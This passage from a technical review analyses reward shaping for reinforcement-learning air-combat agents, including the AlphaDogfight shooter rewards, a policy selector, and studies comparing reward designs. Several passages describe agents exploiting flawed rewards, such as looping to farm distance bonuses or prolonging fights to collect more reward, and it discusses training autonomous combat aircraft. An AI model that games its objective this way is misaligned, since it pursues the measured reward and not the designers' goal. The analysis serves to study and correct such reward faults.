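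Their figures imply, however, that the potential at the goal was not set to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they give a best return of 0.71, whereas a potential of zero at the goal would give −0.1. Keeping the goal's potential did no harm with the four functions they chose, but it could with others. With a potential of −3 at the goal and zero elsewhere, going forward would return 0.9 − 0.81 × 3 = −1.53, while staying put would still return −1, so the best policy would be never to finish.

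In the AlphaDogfight simulation, the leftover from the time limit is negligible for nearly the whole fight, but the leftover from a kill or a crash matters a lot in the last few seconds before the event, when the agent is deciding how to finish the opponent or whether to pull up.

### Why a bonus for distance closed is not quite a potential

Designers often leave the discount factor out of the formula. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, train a drone to reach a target area without being caught by enemy drones. At each step it receives

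−λ(dₜ − dₜ₋₁)

where dₜ is its current distance from the target and λ sets the size of the reward. They call this potential-based, but they train with γ = 0.99. With the potential Φ = −λd, the exact formula gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = −λ(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)λdₜ

The plain bonus lacks the last part, so an agent trained with it receives exact potential-based shaping plus a penalty of 1% of λdₜ at every step. This penalty changes the goal because the agent loses reward for every step it spends far from the target.

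Suppose λ is 1 and an aircraft moves 100 metres closer in one step, waits, and moves 100 metres back 100 steps later. The plain bonus gives it 100 points at the start and takes away 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37, at the end. The aircraft gains about 63 points for returning to where it started, while one that never moved gains none. With the exact formula, both aircraft receive the same total.

This is much milder than the bicycle's reward, because the agent does lose reward by moving away. In Fu and Yang's task, the extra penalty also roughly suits the goal, since the drone should arrive quickly anyway. But it makes a long detour around an enemy's radar worse than it would be under the rest of the reward function, and whether that changes the route depends on how λ compares with the penalty for detection. The two formulas are the same when γ is 1, as in the row of positions above.

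### Slow and failed learning with an exact potential

Hounwanou and colleagues distinguish whether training aims at the right policy from whether it gets there faster, two questions that designers tend to confuse. The theorem addresses only the first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several common learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as using the potentials as initial estimates of how good each state is. The expert's opinion is then a first guess that the agent gradually overwrites with experience. This saves time if the guess is good, but the agent needs time to unlearn a bad one.

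In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much can go wrong during training. Their agent must cross a nine-by-nine grid by finding the one gap in a wall or a line of lava, and it sees only the squares around it. They chose their comparisons in advance and completed 160 training runs. The table shows the results for the lava task with the wider of two fields of view, from ten runs for each kind of reward.

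| Added reward | Success at the end | Deaths in lava, early training | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% | 1 |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53% | 3 |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 29% | 0 |
| Bonus for getting closer, no charge for retreating | 0% | 8% | 10 |

The bonus in the last row causes the same problem as in the bicycle example. An agent can get a return of about 2 from the bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, while the task gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. The agents learned to loop, as they did in ten more runs on the easier wall task. The straight-line potential uses the same distances, but agents learned the task in most runs with it.

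The deaths are harder to anticipate. Both potentials are negative except at the end of an episode, where they are zero, as the theorem requires. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the agent's potential rises to zero and the shaping gives it a positive reward. Halfway across, under the straight-line potential, this reward is about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gets only +0.12. These differences cancel over a whole episode, and dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has not yet experienced many whole episodes responds to the immediate reward, so it dies more often.

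If a designer of a dogfighting agent used minus the distance to the opponent as the potential, hitting the hard deck would bring an immediate reward, which would be larger the farther away the opponent was. Positive potentials avoid this because the agent loses its potential when it crashes. However, it also loses its potential when it wins, which weakens the reward for winning. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep the potential below the reward for reaching the goal. Their goal is worth 1 point and their potentials never exceed 0.9, so reaching the goal always brings a net reward.

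The grid experiments suggest that an inaccurate potential can hurt learning, although Müller and Kudenko also argue that it merely reduces the benefit of shaping. On the wall task with the narrower view, agents with the straight-line potential learned more slowly than agents with no shaping, and the difference was statistically clear. With the better potential, three of ten runs on that task got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small bonus that a negative potential adds at every step, so they raised the potentials to turn the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the cause open.

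The failure rates don't apply to aircraft because the grids are small and the agents had no memory. But the failures show that a designer who has proved a reward harmless in theory still has to watch the training runs.

### Whether a shooter gains by finishing the fight

The theorem does not cover Lockheed Martin's reward functions because none of their terms has the potential-based form. The shooters' rewards also replace the contest's own reward with the designers' gun snap term. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that change rewards during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it. By that distinction, the shooters' rewards are replacements, although their designers call them shaping. Nothing guarantees that these rewards favour the same policies as the contest does, so one has to work out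 which policies they favour.

The rewards might make a quick win worth less than a slow one. Neither shooter receives a bonus for winning. The agent earns 2 to 4 points for each step that the opponent stays in its sights, and the rewards stop when the opponent's health runs out and the fight ends.

The following original calculation applies the published equations to two simple cases. Pope and colleagues do not report these figures. The agent shoots from 1,500 feet in one case and from 2,700 feet in the other. In both, the agent holds its nose exactly on the opponent, the opponent starts with a health of 1 and does not shoot back, and both aircraft are well above the hard deck.

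The contest's damage formula gives the length of each attack. At 1,500 feet the opponent loses (3000 − 1500) / 2500 = 0.6 of its health per second, so it lasts 1.67 seconds, or about 83 steps. At 2,700 feet it loses 0.12 per second and lasts 8.33 seconds, or about 417 steps.

The other terms are practically zero, so the gun snap term determines the reward per step. The Conservative Shooter earns 3.000 per step at 1,500 feet and 2.946 at 2,700 feet, while the Aggressive Shooter earns 3.474 and 2.171 at the same distances.

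A constant reward r over n steps has a return of

r × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99)

For 83 steps the reward is multiplied by 56.6, and for 417 steps by 98.5.

| | Quick win from 1,500 ft | Slow win from 2,700 ft |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Shooter | 3.000 × 56.6 = 170 | 2.946 × 98.5 = 290 |
| Aggressive Shooter | 3.474 × 56.6 = 197 | 2.171 × 98.5 = 214 |

Both shooters earn more from the slow win. The Conservative Shooter earns about 70% more, and 2,700 feet is close to its most rewarding distance. The Aggressive Shooter earns only 9% more, but its extra weight on close shots is still too small to make up for the shorter fight. Its most rewarding distance is about 2,500 feet, where a win returns 222.

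The contest gives no credit for taking longer, and a slow attack gives the opponent five times as long to escape, so a pilot would normally want the quick win. But the Conservative Shooter can earn more from a slow attack than from a quick win, even if the slow attack fails. If the agent holds the opponent in its sights at 2,700 feet for two seconds and then loses it, the opponent still has three-quarters of its health, but the agent has already collected about 187 points. It may lose some of them later, depending on where the two aircraft end up.

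A large enough bonus for winning would correct this. A reward of 3 per step that never ended would have a return of 300, so with a win bonus of 300 the Conservative Shooter would lose nothing by finishing. The quick win would then be worth about 300 and the slow one about 295. With a bonus of only 10 or 20 points, though that is several times the reward per step, the slow win would still be worth much more than the quick one.

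### The effect of tenfold health

Pope and colleagues trained the shooters with both aircraft at ten times the normal health of 1, so that exchanges of fire would last longer and give the agent more examples to learn from. With normal health, fights tended to end soon after the first gun snap, sometimes one step later, so the agent's stored experience contained few examples of shooting or being shot at. The contest's gun needs at least a second to destroy an undamaged aircraft, so the one-step cases presumably ended some other way, perhaps with a crash.

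It also changed which win earns more reward. The quick win now takes 833 steps (about 17 seconds) and the slow one 4,167 (about 83 seconds).

| | Health | Quick win from 1,500 ft | Slow win from 2,700 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Shooter | 1 | 170 | 290 |
| Conservative Shooter | 10 | 300 | 295 |
| Aggressive Shooter | 1 | 197 | 214 |
| Aggressive Shooter | 10 | 347 | 217 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than ten seconds away hardly count. Both attacks last longer than that when the opponent has ten times the usual health, so the return from the start of the attack depends almost entirely on the reward per step, not on when the fight ends. The Conservative Shooter earns nearly the same reward per step at either distance, while the Aggressive Shooter earns 60% more from close range.

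The figures for tenfold health fit the behaviour that Pope and colleagues describe much better than those for normal health. They write that the Aggressive Shooter takes the shots that do the most damage, even if this leaves it open to a counter-manoeuvre. But with normal health, its reward would have favoured standing off at 2,500 feet. They write that the Conservative Shooter gives priority to a position from which it can keep scoring, even if it scores little. This fits tenfold health, where it has almost nothing to gain from moving closer, although with normal health it would have had a positive reason to stay back.

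So a change that the designers made to collect more useful examples probably also produced the Aggressive Shooter's distinctive behaviour. The comparison can't prove this, because real opponents turn and shoot back, and holding the nose within one degree of a target for 83 seconds is unrealistic. But it shows that the same equations can encourage different behaviour when something outside them changes.

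The discount factor has a similar influence. A designer might raise it from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent look further ahead. With tenfold health, the Conservative Shooter's return would then be about 1,700 for the quick win and about 2,900 for the slow win, which would fully restore the incentive to prolong the fight. Designers should therefore repeat the calculation whenever they change the health, the discount factor or the length of a fight.

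### Why a fighting style usually cannot be a potential

Lockheed Martin's designers could have written their hints as potentials to avoid changing the goal, but not the terms that gave the agents their styles. The team wanted three agents that fought differently, so the agents' rewards needed different best policies. Suppose each of the three policies had instead received the contest's damage reward plus its own potential-based term, one favouring positions behind the opponent and the others favouring shots at different ranges. By the theorem, all three would have had the same best policies. Any difference between the trained agents would have come from unfinished training, and more training would have tended to remove it.

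A potential can still express advice about style, but only when the style is a means of winning. Pilots who say "get behind him" may mean that this is how fights are won. The designer can then write the advice as a potential, and the agent remains free to discover that head-on attacks work better under the contest's rules. Or the pilots may mean that the agent should fight from behind even when head-on attacks would score better, because such attacks are too dangerous in a real aircraft. The designer then needs an ordinary reward term, which the agent can't learn to disregard. Since pilots may use the same words for both, the designer has to ask which they mean.

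One reward function can also combine both kinds of term. The theorem holds for any starting reward, including one that already favours a style. A designer could write the win bonus and the few terms that define the style as ordinary rewards, and use potentials for everything that only helps the agent learn, such as turning towards the opponent. Only the ordinary terms would then need a check like the one above.

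With exact potential-based shaping, a policy that gains 20 points of shaped return also gains 20 points on the real task. Rewards like the shooters' do not preserve this fixed relation. At normal health, the Conservative Shooter's return could rise from 170 to 290 while its wins became five times slower. This would look like steady improvement on a training graph, and designers could detect the slowdown only from a separate record of wins, losses and the time they took.

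## Training the behaviours and combining them in one agent

An agent learns only from the situations it meets in training. For example, if the opponent never points its nose at the agent, the penalty for the opponent's gun snaps never applies, so a reckless policy earns the same reward as a careful one. A behaviour therefore depends on its starting positions and opponents as well as its reward function. Pope and colleagues gave the behaviours different starting positions and changed the opponents as training progressed. They then trained another policy, the policy selector, to switch between the finished behaviours during a fight.

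### Starting positions

Both shooter policies started every training fight with one aircraft inside the other's gun cone. The agent was the attacker in half of these fights and the target in the rest. The Control Zone policy started half of its fights this way and the other half from random positions, attitudes and speeds. All three policies had a 25% bias towards low-altitude starts, which presumably gave them practice near the hard deck.

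The team trained the agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains the networks on samples from it. The buffer held five million steps, or about 28 hours of flight at 50 steps per second. If neither aircraft gets a shot in most of those hours, the gun snap terms hardly affect what the agent learns, however large their weights. The firing-position starts and the tenfold health both put more shooting into the buffer.

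However, an agent that starts in a position to shoot gets less practice at reaching one. The Control Zone policy's better results from neutral starts, where neither aircraft has an advantage, may therefore come partly from its much wider range of training starts. The reward and the starting positions changed together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

Starting positions also matter in testing, because a test with only advantageous starts may not reveal differences between agents. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) compares three agents that had to attack a target in level flight. All three could do it from an advantageous start, but one hardly ever succeeded from a neutral start.

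### Choosing opponents

Lockheed Martin's agents first trained against scripted opponents that the team considered easy. Once an agent's win/loss ratio passed 50%, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the combined agent, individual behaviours and imitations of rival teams' agents. The team used thirty opponents in all, besides self-play.

After the agent had fought each opponent 100 times and was winning often enough overall, its last 100 results against each opponent determined how often it faced that opponent again. Harder opponents came up more often, but each opponent's share of the fights was kept between 0.2% and 11.7%, compared with an even share of about 3.3%. The article describes the probabilities as proportional to the win/loss ratio. This presumably means the opponent's ratio, since using the agent's would favour opponents it already beat.

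The method resembles prioritised fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against a pool of past opponents and faces the harder ones more often. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two problems with ordinary self-play that this addresses: the agent adapts too closely to a single opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones.

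In *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), the full method won 81.8% of its fights. It won 75.8% without the component that picks opponents and 75.4% without the curriculum.

Lockheed Martin's team also used results against individual opponents to decide which behaviours to combine. If one opponent caused many crashes into the hard deck, for instance, the team knew that the agent needed a behaviour with better low-altitude tactics.

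### The policy selector

The team froze the networks of the three trained behaviours, then trained the selector to choose among them. The selector receives the positions, speeds and angles of both aircraft ten times per simulated second and picks one behaviour, which flies the next five steps. Freezing makes the selector's task easier, because the effect of choosing a behaviour doesn't change while the selector is learning. It also saved time, because the team could try many selectors without retraining the behaviours. A selector took up to a week to train, much less than a behaviour.

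*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes a different kind of hierarchy, in which the upper level commands a change of heading and a lower-level controller carries it out. Each of Lockheed Martin's behaviours, by contrast, can fly an entire fight alone.

In the version that went to the final event, the selector's reward has four terms:

- +5 for a gun snap by the agent
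- −5 for a gun snap by the opponent
- up to −1 for the track angle, in direct proportion to the angle
- up to −4 for flying near the hard deck

The selector's reward has no terms for getting behind the opponent, closing the distance or avoiding an overshoot. Pope and colleagues wanted the gun snap terms to dominate because they resemble the contest's damage score. They resemble it only partly, because the selector's reward for a hit depends on range in the same way as the Conservative Shooter's, so it gives little credit for the closest hits.

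The selector also has a longer time horizon than the behaviours. Both use a discount factor of 0.99, but the selector takes only ten steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its value, compared with less than 1% for the behaviours. The selector can therefore go a few seconds without a shot to gain a better position later. In one example against the Conservative Shooter, the combined agent closes in, overshoots after about ten seconds, recovers, and wins after a run of gun snaps between about 22 and 26 seconds.

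### What the selector can and cannot correct

Separating the two levels of reward limits the harm that a stylised term can do. The Control Zone policy is penalised for being in front of its opponent, so it avoids head-on passes, even ones the agent could win. The selector's reward doesn't include that penalty, so if turning away leads to fewer gun snaps, the selector can learn to choose one of the shooter policies for such passes and use Control Zone where it helps.

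The selector will also discard a style that the designers wanted for its own sake. If they had added the position term to rule out head-on attacks, the Control Zone policy would avoid them, but the selector would switch to a shooter whenever a head-on attack scored better. A rule that must always hold therefore has to be in the selector's reward as well, or in every behaviour. The team included the hard deck in the selector's reward because switching between behaviours could still take the aircraft too low, even though all three already avoided it.

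The selector also cannot correct a fault that all the behaviours share. All three have an incentive to break off a head-on pass at close range, so none of them has learned to press such an attack. The selector's own reward does not favour pressing the attack either.

The selector's reward can also have faults. The earlier comparison between a quick win from 1,500 feet and a slow one from 2,700 feet can be repeated for the selector, with ten steps per second and 5 points for a hit. This calculation is also original to this report.

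| Health | Quick win from 1,500 ft | Slow win from 2,700 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 278 |
| 10 | 407 | 491 |

The slow win is worth more in both cases, and three and a half times as much at normal health. The selector's longer time horizon makes the problem worse, because more of the extra hits count. It can't fly a slow attack itself, but it can favour whichever behaviour prolongs the fight. It doesn't observe either aircraft's health, so it can't detect when one more hit would win.

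### Testing the combined agents

The team tested 13 versions of the combined agent. Each version flew 100 fights against each of three opponents, which were Agent 1 (the first version) and the two shooters flying alone. The fights used 50 starting scenarios, each flown from both sides, with a nearly equal mix of offensive, defensive and neutral positions. The table gives wins minus losses for eight of the versions.

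| Agent | Behaviours | Selector's terms besides gun snaps | Against Agent 1 | Against Conservative Shooter | Against Aggressive Shooter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control Zone, Conservative | adverse angle, hard deck | +40 | +7 | +5 | 52 |
| 6 | Control Zone, Aggressive | adverse angle, hard deck | +35 | +25 | +35 | 95 |
| 7 | all three | track angle, hard deck | +34 | +31 | +46 | 111 |
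| 9a | all three | track angle, hard deck | +38 | +32 | +46 | 116 |
| 9b | all three | track angle, hard deck | +49 | +36 | +49 | 134 |
| 10 | all three | none | +43 | +12 | +36 | 91 |
| 11a | all three | track angle, hard deck | +46 | +36 | +37 | 119 |
| 11b | all three | track angle, hard deck | +47 | +43 | +36 | 126 |

A selector alone was not enough to beat a single behaviour by a wide margin. Agent 1 beat the Conservative Shooter, one of its own two behaviours, by only 49 wins to 42. Agent 9b, which the team entered in the final event, beat the same opponent by 62 to 26 and the Aggressive Shooter by 65 to 16.

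Chance accounts for some of the differences. Each fight adds 1, 0 or −1 to the total, so if the fights are independent, a total over 300 of them has a standard deviation of roughly 14. The standard deviation of the difference between two totals is about 20, so only gaps of around 40 or more can be clearly distinguished from chance. The rise of 82 points from Agent 1 to Agent 9b is well beyond that, but Agent 9b's lead of 8 over Agent 11b is far too small. Agents 9a and 9b differ by 18 points, though the only listed difference between them is one more day of training. The team also chose 9b because it had the highest total in this test, so its 134 probably includes some luck.

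Dogfights are so sensitive to small differences that chance matters even when nothing in the simulation is random. The team found that the same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. It then truncated the decimals of the agent's inputs and outputs. The figure of 14 also leaves out any variation between training runs, which could be larger.

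Agent 1 won 58 fights and lost 18 against itself, which is hard to explain because two identical agents that fly both sides of every scenario should win about equally often. Either the two copies differed in some way or the test favoured the agent under evaluation, and Pope and colleagues don't comment on it. Agent 9b scored +49 against Agent 1, only 9 points more than Agent 1's own +40. The other 73 of the 82 points that 9b gained overall came from fights against the two shooters.

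Those shooters were familiar opponents, since both were among 9b's own behaviours and the training opponents also included individual behaviours. The final event was a more independent test because it used other teams' agents.

### What the selector's extra terms contributed

Agent 10 provides the closest test of the selector's reward shaping. Its selector earned reward only for gun snaps, and the agent scored 91, against 119 and 126 for Agents 11a and 11b. Those gaps are less than two standard deviations. Agents 11a and 11b also took 40% of their training starts from positions like those in the contest, which the test resembled, compared with 25% for Agent 10. Agent 9b had the same mix of starts as Agent 10, but its Control Zone policy had trained for three weeks instead of four.

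Agent 10 lost 59 of its 300 fights, while 9b, 11a and 11b each lost between 57 and 60. But it won only 150, compared with between 179 and 191 for the others, so it had many more draws. This is probably because, without the track angle term, Agent 10's selector received no reward while neither aircraft had a shot, so it had little immediate incentive to turn back towards the opponent.

Removing the hard deck term had no visible effect. Agent 10, without the term, and Agent 11b, with it, each lost three fights by flying too low. The behaviours' own training seems to have been enough.

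Agent 10 also shows that a hierarchy reduces the problem of rare rewards. Its selector's reward was almost as sparse as the contest's, but the agent still won half its fights because the behaviours the selector chose from could already get it into a firing position.

### Commanders for whole teams

Later designs apply the same division to fights between teams. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-dimensional simulation with two types of aircraft. A fight policy and an escape policy are trained for each type and then frozen. A commander policy directs each aircraft either to escape or to attack a particular one of the two nearest opponents. The fight policy trains in five stages, first against stationary targets and finally against a mixture of its own earlier versions.

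The commander earns 1 point for a kill and loses 1 when one of its own aircraft is shot down and 2 when one leaves the area. It also gains or loses 0.1 for how well an order suits the situation, for example when it orders an attack on an opponent that is close and nearly straight ahead. In the best configuration, the commander won 63.7% of 1,000 fights with this term and 55.9% without it. The term raised the win rate in six of the eight configurations and lowered it slightly in the other two. As with Lockheed Martin's track angle term, a small, frequent reward term seems to help the upper level even when the lower level has finished learning.

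Selmonaj and colleagues saw aircraft flee even under the fight policy, for instance when they greatly outnumbered their opponents, and suspect that the policy had too little training in such uneven fights. A commander can order an attack, but how the aircraft respond depends on what the frozen policy learned.

A three-dimensional successor, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), has three frozen policies: engage, attack and defend. Its commander earns between 1 and 5 points for a kill, with more for attacks from behind, and loses 5 when an aircraft crashes or is destroyed. This commander therefore earns less if it ignores the preference for attacking from behind, whereas Lockheed Martin's selector loses no reward for doing so.

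The hierarchical team won 83% to 90% of its fights, depending on team size, while a single network without a hierarchy won none. That network also trained without the curriculum, so the hierarchy may not explain the whole gap. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed lower-level policies may adapt poorly to new situations.

### Roles without a reward for cooperation

Designers training a team of agents must also decide whether to reward cooperation. In the two-dimensional study, adding half of the teammates' rewards to each aircraft's own produced the worst results of the three reward schemes compared. One type of aircraft earned more reward and the other less, which suggested that some agents were being rewarded for their teammates' work.

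Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, deliberately give no reward for cooperative manoeuvres. Their agents fight two against two with missiles, beyond visual range. An upper-level policy gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, which it keeps for a fixed interval so that its teammate can anticipate what it will do. A lower-level policy then chooses manoeuvres to suit the role. Both levels train together, so the lower one can adapt to the roles, which a frozen behaviour can't do. The aircraft share rewards for kills and wins, but no term rewards them for attacking the same target. Leaders and supporters also have the same reward function, so the differences between the roles emerge from training.

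Expert knowledge still enters training through a prediction task. The network also has to predict which enemy deserves priority, and a hand-written formula supplies the correct answers. The formula favours enemies that are close, that the agent has locked on radar, or that friendly missiles are already tracking, so it teaches the network to recognise a good shared target. Unlike a reward term, it doesn't change the return, so an aircraft is not directly penalised for attacking a different target.

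The method reached a peak win rate of 87% in training and averaged 69.9% in a tournament against other learning methods, with 200 fights per pairing. In one recorded fight, the supporter flew straight ahead to draw the enemy's fire while the leader went round the side to attack, a manoeuvre that is not described in either the reward or the priority formula.

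## Comparing expert rewards with other ways to train

All 13 of Lockheed Martin's combined agents used behaviours trained on shaped rewards, so the tests can't show how well an agent would have fought without shaping. Finding out requires comparing agents that differ only in their reward. Researchers have run a few such comparisons in air combat and in games, and in several of them the expert's additions to the reward made the agent worse. The alternatives to expert rewards also need expertise, but in other forms, such as recorded flights or a well-chosen series of practice tasks.

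### Three ways to reward a missile shot

One of the most direct comparisons comes from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) trained a pair of simulated fighters to beat a single opponent beyond visual range. The agents learned by dynamic scripting instead of with neural networks. For each fight, this method builds a short script from a library of hand-written rules, such as turning 180 degrees if the aircraft detects an incoming missile. After the fight, it raises or lowers the weights of the rules in the script, and rules with higher weights are more likely to appear in later scripts.

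Luck complicates the learning. A good shot can miss and a poor one can hit, so an agent may lose reward for a sound decision or gain it for a bad one. The team compared three rewards:

- The outcome reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
- The domain-knowledge reward gives three-quarters of its weight to winning and the rest to the use of time and missiles. A quick win with one missile earns the most. A long defeat with many shots earns more than a quick defeat with none.
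- The kill-probability reward depends on how likely each missile was to hit, whether or not it did.

In the doctoral thesis *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) repeated the experiment with a different missile model. The table gives the final win rates, averaged over 150 training runs for each combination.

| Opponent's tactic | Outcome | Domain knowledge | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic patrol | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
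| Fires only at close range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evades missiles | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixture of the three | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

The domain-knowledge reward made no significant difference to the average. In the 2015 experiment, it did worse than the plain outcome reward against three of the four tactics. The kill-probability reward had the best result in every row of both experiments. The thesis reports a 12.6% gain for it over the outcome reward, a relative figure that corresponds to a rise of 8 percentage points in the win rate.

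Toubman attributes the failure of the domain knowledge to the terms for time and missiles. The printed formulas suggest a more specific cause, which the thesis does not mention. After each encounter, the program changes the weights of the rules it used by

max(100 × (reward − 0.5), −25)

A defeat earns at most 0.25 under the domain-knowledge reward, and every reward from 0 to 0.25 lowers the weights by the same 25. The agents therefore learned nothing from the difference between a narrow defeat and a quick one, although the reward was designed to teach them that difference. A win earns between 0.75 and 1, which raises the weights by 25 to 50, while the outcome reward raises them by 50 for every win, so the expert's preferences only weakened the effect of slow or wasteful wins.

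The kill-probability reward deals with luck directly. Missiles do no harm during training with this reward, so the encounter continues after each one reaches its target. For the first missile to arrive, the team that fired it receives a reward equal to the missile's probability of a kill. For each later missile, the reward is its kill probability multiplied by 1 minus the rewards already given to either team. If the first missile has a 10% chance and the second an 80% chance, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second figure is also the probability that the first missile misses and the second hits. Given the missiles both sides fired, a team's total reward is therefore its chance of scoring the first hit, which decides the encounter.

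This reward has the same goal as the outcome reward but averages out most of the luck. It still needs an expert to say how likely a missile is to hit from a given distance, but the expert doesn't have to say how anyone should fight. If the missile model is wrong, the reward will favour the wrong shots. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that their model, in which the hit probability depends only on the distance flown, is highly simplified.

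Part of the gain may come from the weight formula. If a script has a 40% chance of winning each encounter, its rules gain 50 points in 40% of encounters under the outcome reward and lose 25 in the rest, so they rise by 5 points on average. Under the kill-probability reward, they lose 10 points every time. The outcome reward therefore reinforced mediocre scripts that the kill-probability reward discouraged, and a different formula might have narrowed the gap.

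Dynamic scripting took only 100 to 150 encounters per run, and an instructor can read the finished script. This is possible because experts have already written the rules in its library. The method can only recombine those rules, so it won't produce a manoeuvre that nobody put there.

### Faster learning and lower scores

Neural networks start without such a library, so extra rewards can help them more. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) measured this benefit in a simulated game of capture the flag between two marine robots at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The learning agent defends a flag by getting within 10 metres of the attacker. It receives points only for events such as a tag or a captured flag, and loses points if it leaves the field.

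The researchers added a reward for being near the attacker and a penalty for being near the edge of the field. They describe these terms as potential-based, but the printed formulas are ordinary rewards for position, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply. They then trained defenders against an easy attacker, which follows a fixed path, and a hard one, which dodges.

Against the easy attacker, shaping shortened training and hardly affected the final score. Against the hard attacker, it also shortened training, but the final score was about 20% lower than with the game's own points. Doubling the slopes of the added terms closed this gap in score and cut the training needed from about 550,000 steps to 400,000. The effect of doubling against the easy attacker is less clear, because one passage reports slower learning and lower scores while another reports a small improvement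 in speed.

The best reward term depended on the opponent. The edge penalty kept the defender near the middle of the field, so it helped more against the easy attacker, which ran close to the middle. The hard attacker used the space this left open, so the chase reward helped more against it. With both terms together, the defender scored worse against the hard attacker than with either alone, because it often went out of bounds while chasing. Kliem and Dasgupta fixed this by making the edge penalty about twice as strong as the chase reward. Each training run took about 16 hours, so even a two-term reward can take days to balance.

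Kliem and Dasgupta also tried an energy-saving term that rewarded the defender for stopping or repeating its last action. The defender's score against the hard attacker fell by 50–60%. It learned to wait beside its flag, let the attacker take it, and tag the attacker on the way out. They count this as a success because the agent learned an objective that is not in the game's rules. A designer who wanted a defender that saves energy might agree, but the result would be a failure if the term was meant as a minor refinement.

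The strongest evidence for shaping in this study comes from training against both attackers. When the opponent changed at random between training episodes, defenders rewarded only with the game's points had not settled on a policy after 800,000 steps, while those with the doubled terms had. When defenders trained against one attacker and then the other, the unshaped defenders got worse against the first as they learned to beat the second, while the shaped defenders kept their skill. Shaping did little to help defenders against an attacker they had never trained against.

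### Penalties and bonuses

Designers were already struggling to set the size of shaping terms in 2016. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom from screen pixels. Early versions fired constantly to hit any enemy that might cross the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't stop this, and with a large one they never fired at all.

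Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agent couldn't reliably recognise enemies. If so, no penalty, whatever its size, could have worked, because the agent couldn't tell a wasted shot from a useful one. They trained the network to also predict whether an enemy was on the screen, and the agent's performance improved greatly. They still gave the final agent penalties for shooting and losing health, and rewards for kills and picking up useful objects. Against the game's built-in opponents, it made 5.12 kills per death, compared with 1.52 for human players.

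Selmonaj and colleagues asked whether an agent that only has to escape needs any positive reward. Their escape policy lost 2 points when its aircraft was destroyed, 2 when it destroyed a teammate and 5 when it left the area. They compared it with two policies that had the same penalties plus a reward term at every step. The first gained 0.1 when it was more than 13 km from its opponents and lost 0.1 when it was within 6 km. The second used the same distances, but gained 0.1 only if it also flew faster than 600 knots and lost 0.1 only if it also flew slower than 300 knots.

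The policy with penalties alone survived longest in training, by a small margin, although both additions seem sensible. In the evaluation, the other policies had more defeats, especially the one with the speed condition. Recordings showed that the faster aircraft flew out of the area more often.

Selmonaj and colleagues explain that the bonuses could add up to more than the penalty for being destroyed. Twenty steps at long range are enough to cancel the penalty, and an episode lasts up to 300 steps. But a positive total doesn't by itself make destruction attractive, because a destroyed aircraft also loses its future bonuses.

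The penalty for being close may have done more harm. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.95. If an aircraft stays within 6 km of its opponents for n steps and is then destroyed, its return is

−0.1 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95) − 2 × 0.95ⁿ = −2

The return is −2 for any number of steps n before destruction, so an aircraft that can't get away gains nothing by surviving longer. With the original penalties alone, the return is −2 × 0.95ⁿ, so each further step of survival reduces the loss, which is only 0.72 after 20 steps. This calculation, which is not in the paper, applies to the version without the speed condition. The version with the speed condition has no penalty above 300 knots, so its poor results probably come mostly from leaving the area.

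Penalties alone suit an escape policy because survival is its whole task and an untrained aircraft gets shot down often enough to learn from it. An attacker trained only on penalties would learn to avoid fighting. Even one extra penalty can make an agent more likely to do so. When Selmonaj and colleagues also penalised an aircraft for being shot down by its own teammate, their fight policy caused fewer such accidents, but more of its fights ended in a draw.

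### Self-play and curricula

The team at Johns Hopkins APL avoided most of this balancing by using the game's own score. In its training system, the Coliseum, the newest agent fights saved copies of earlier agents. The system estimates the copies' strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, and picks stronger opponents more often. Once the agent wins a set share of its fights, the system adds a copy of it to the collection and moves to the next stage of the curriculum.

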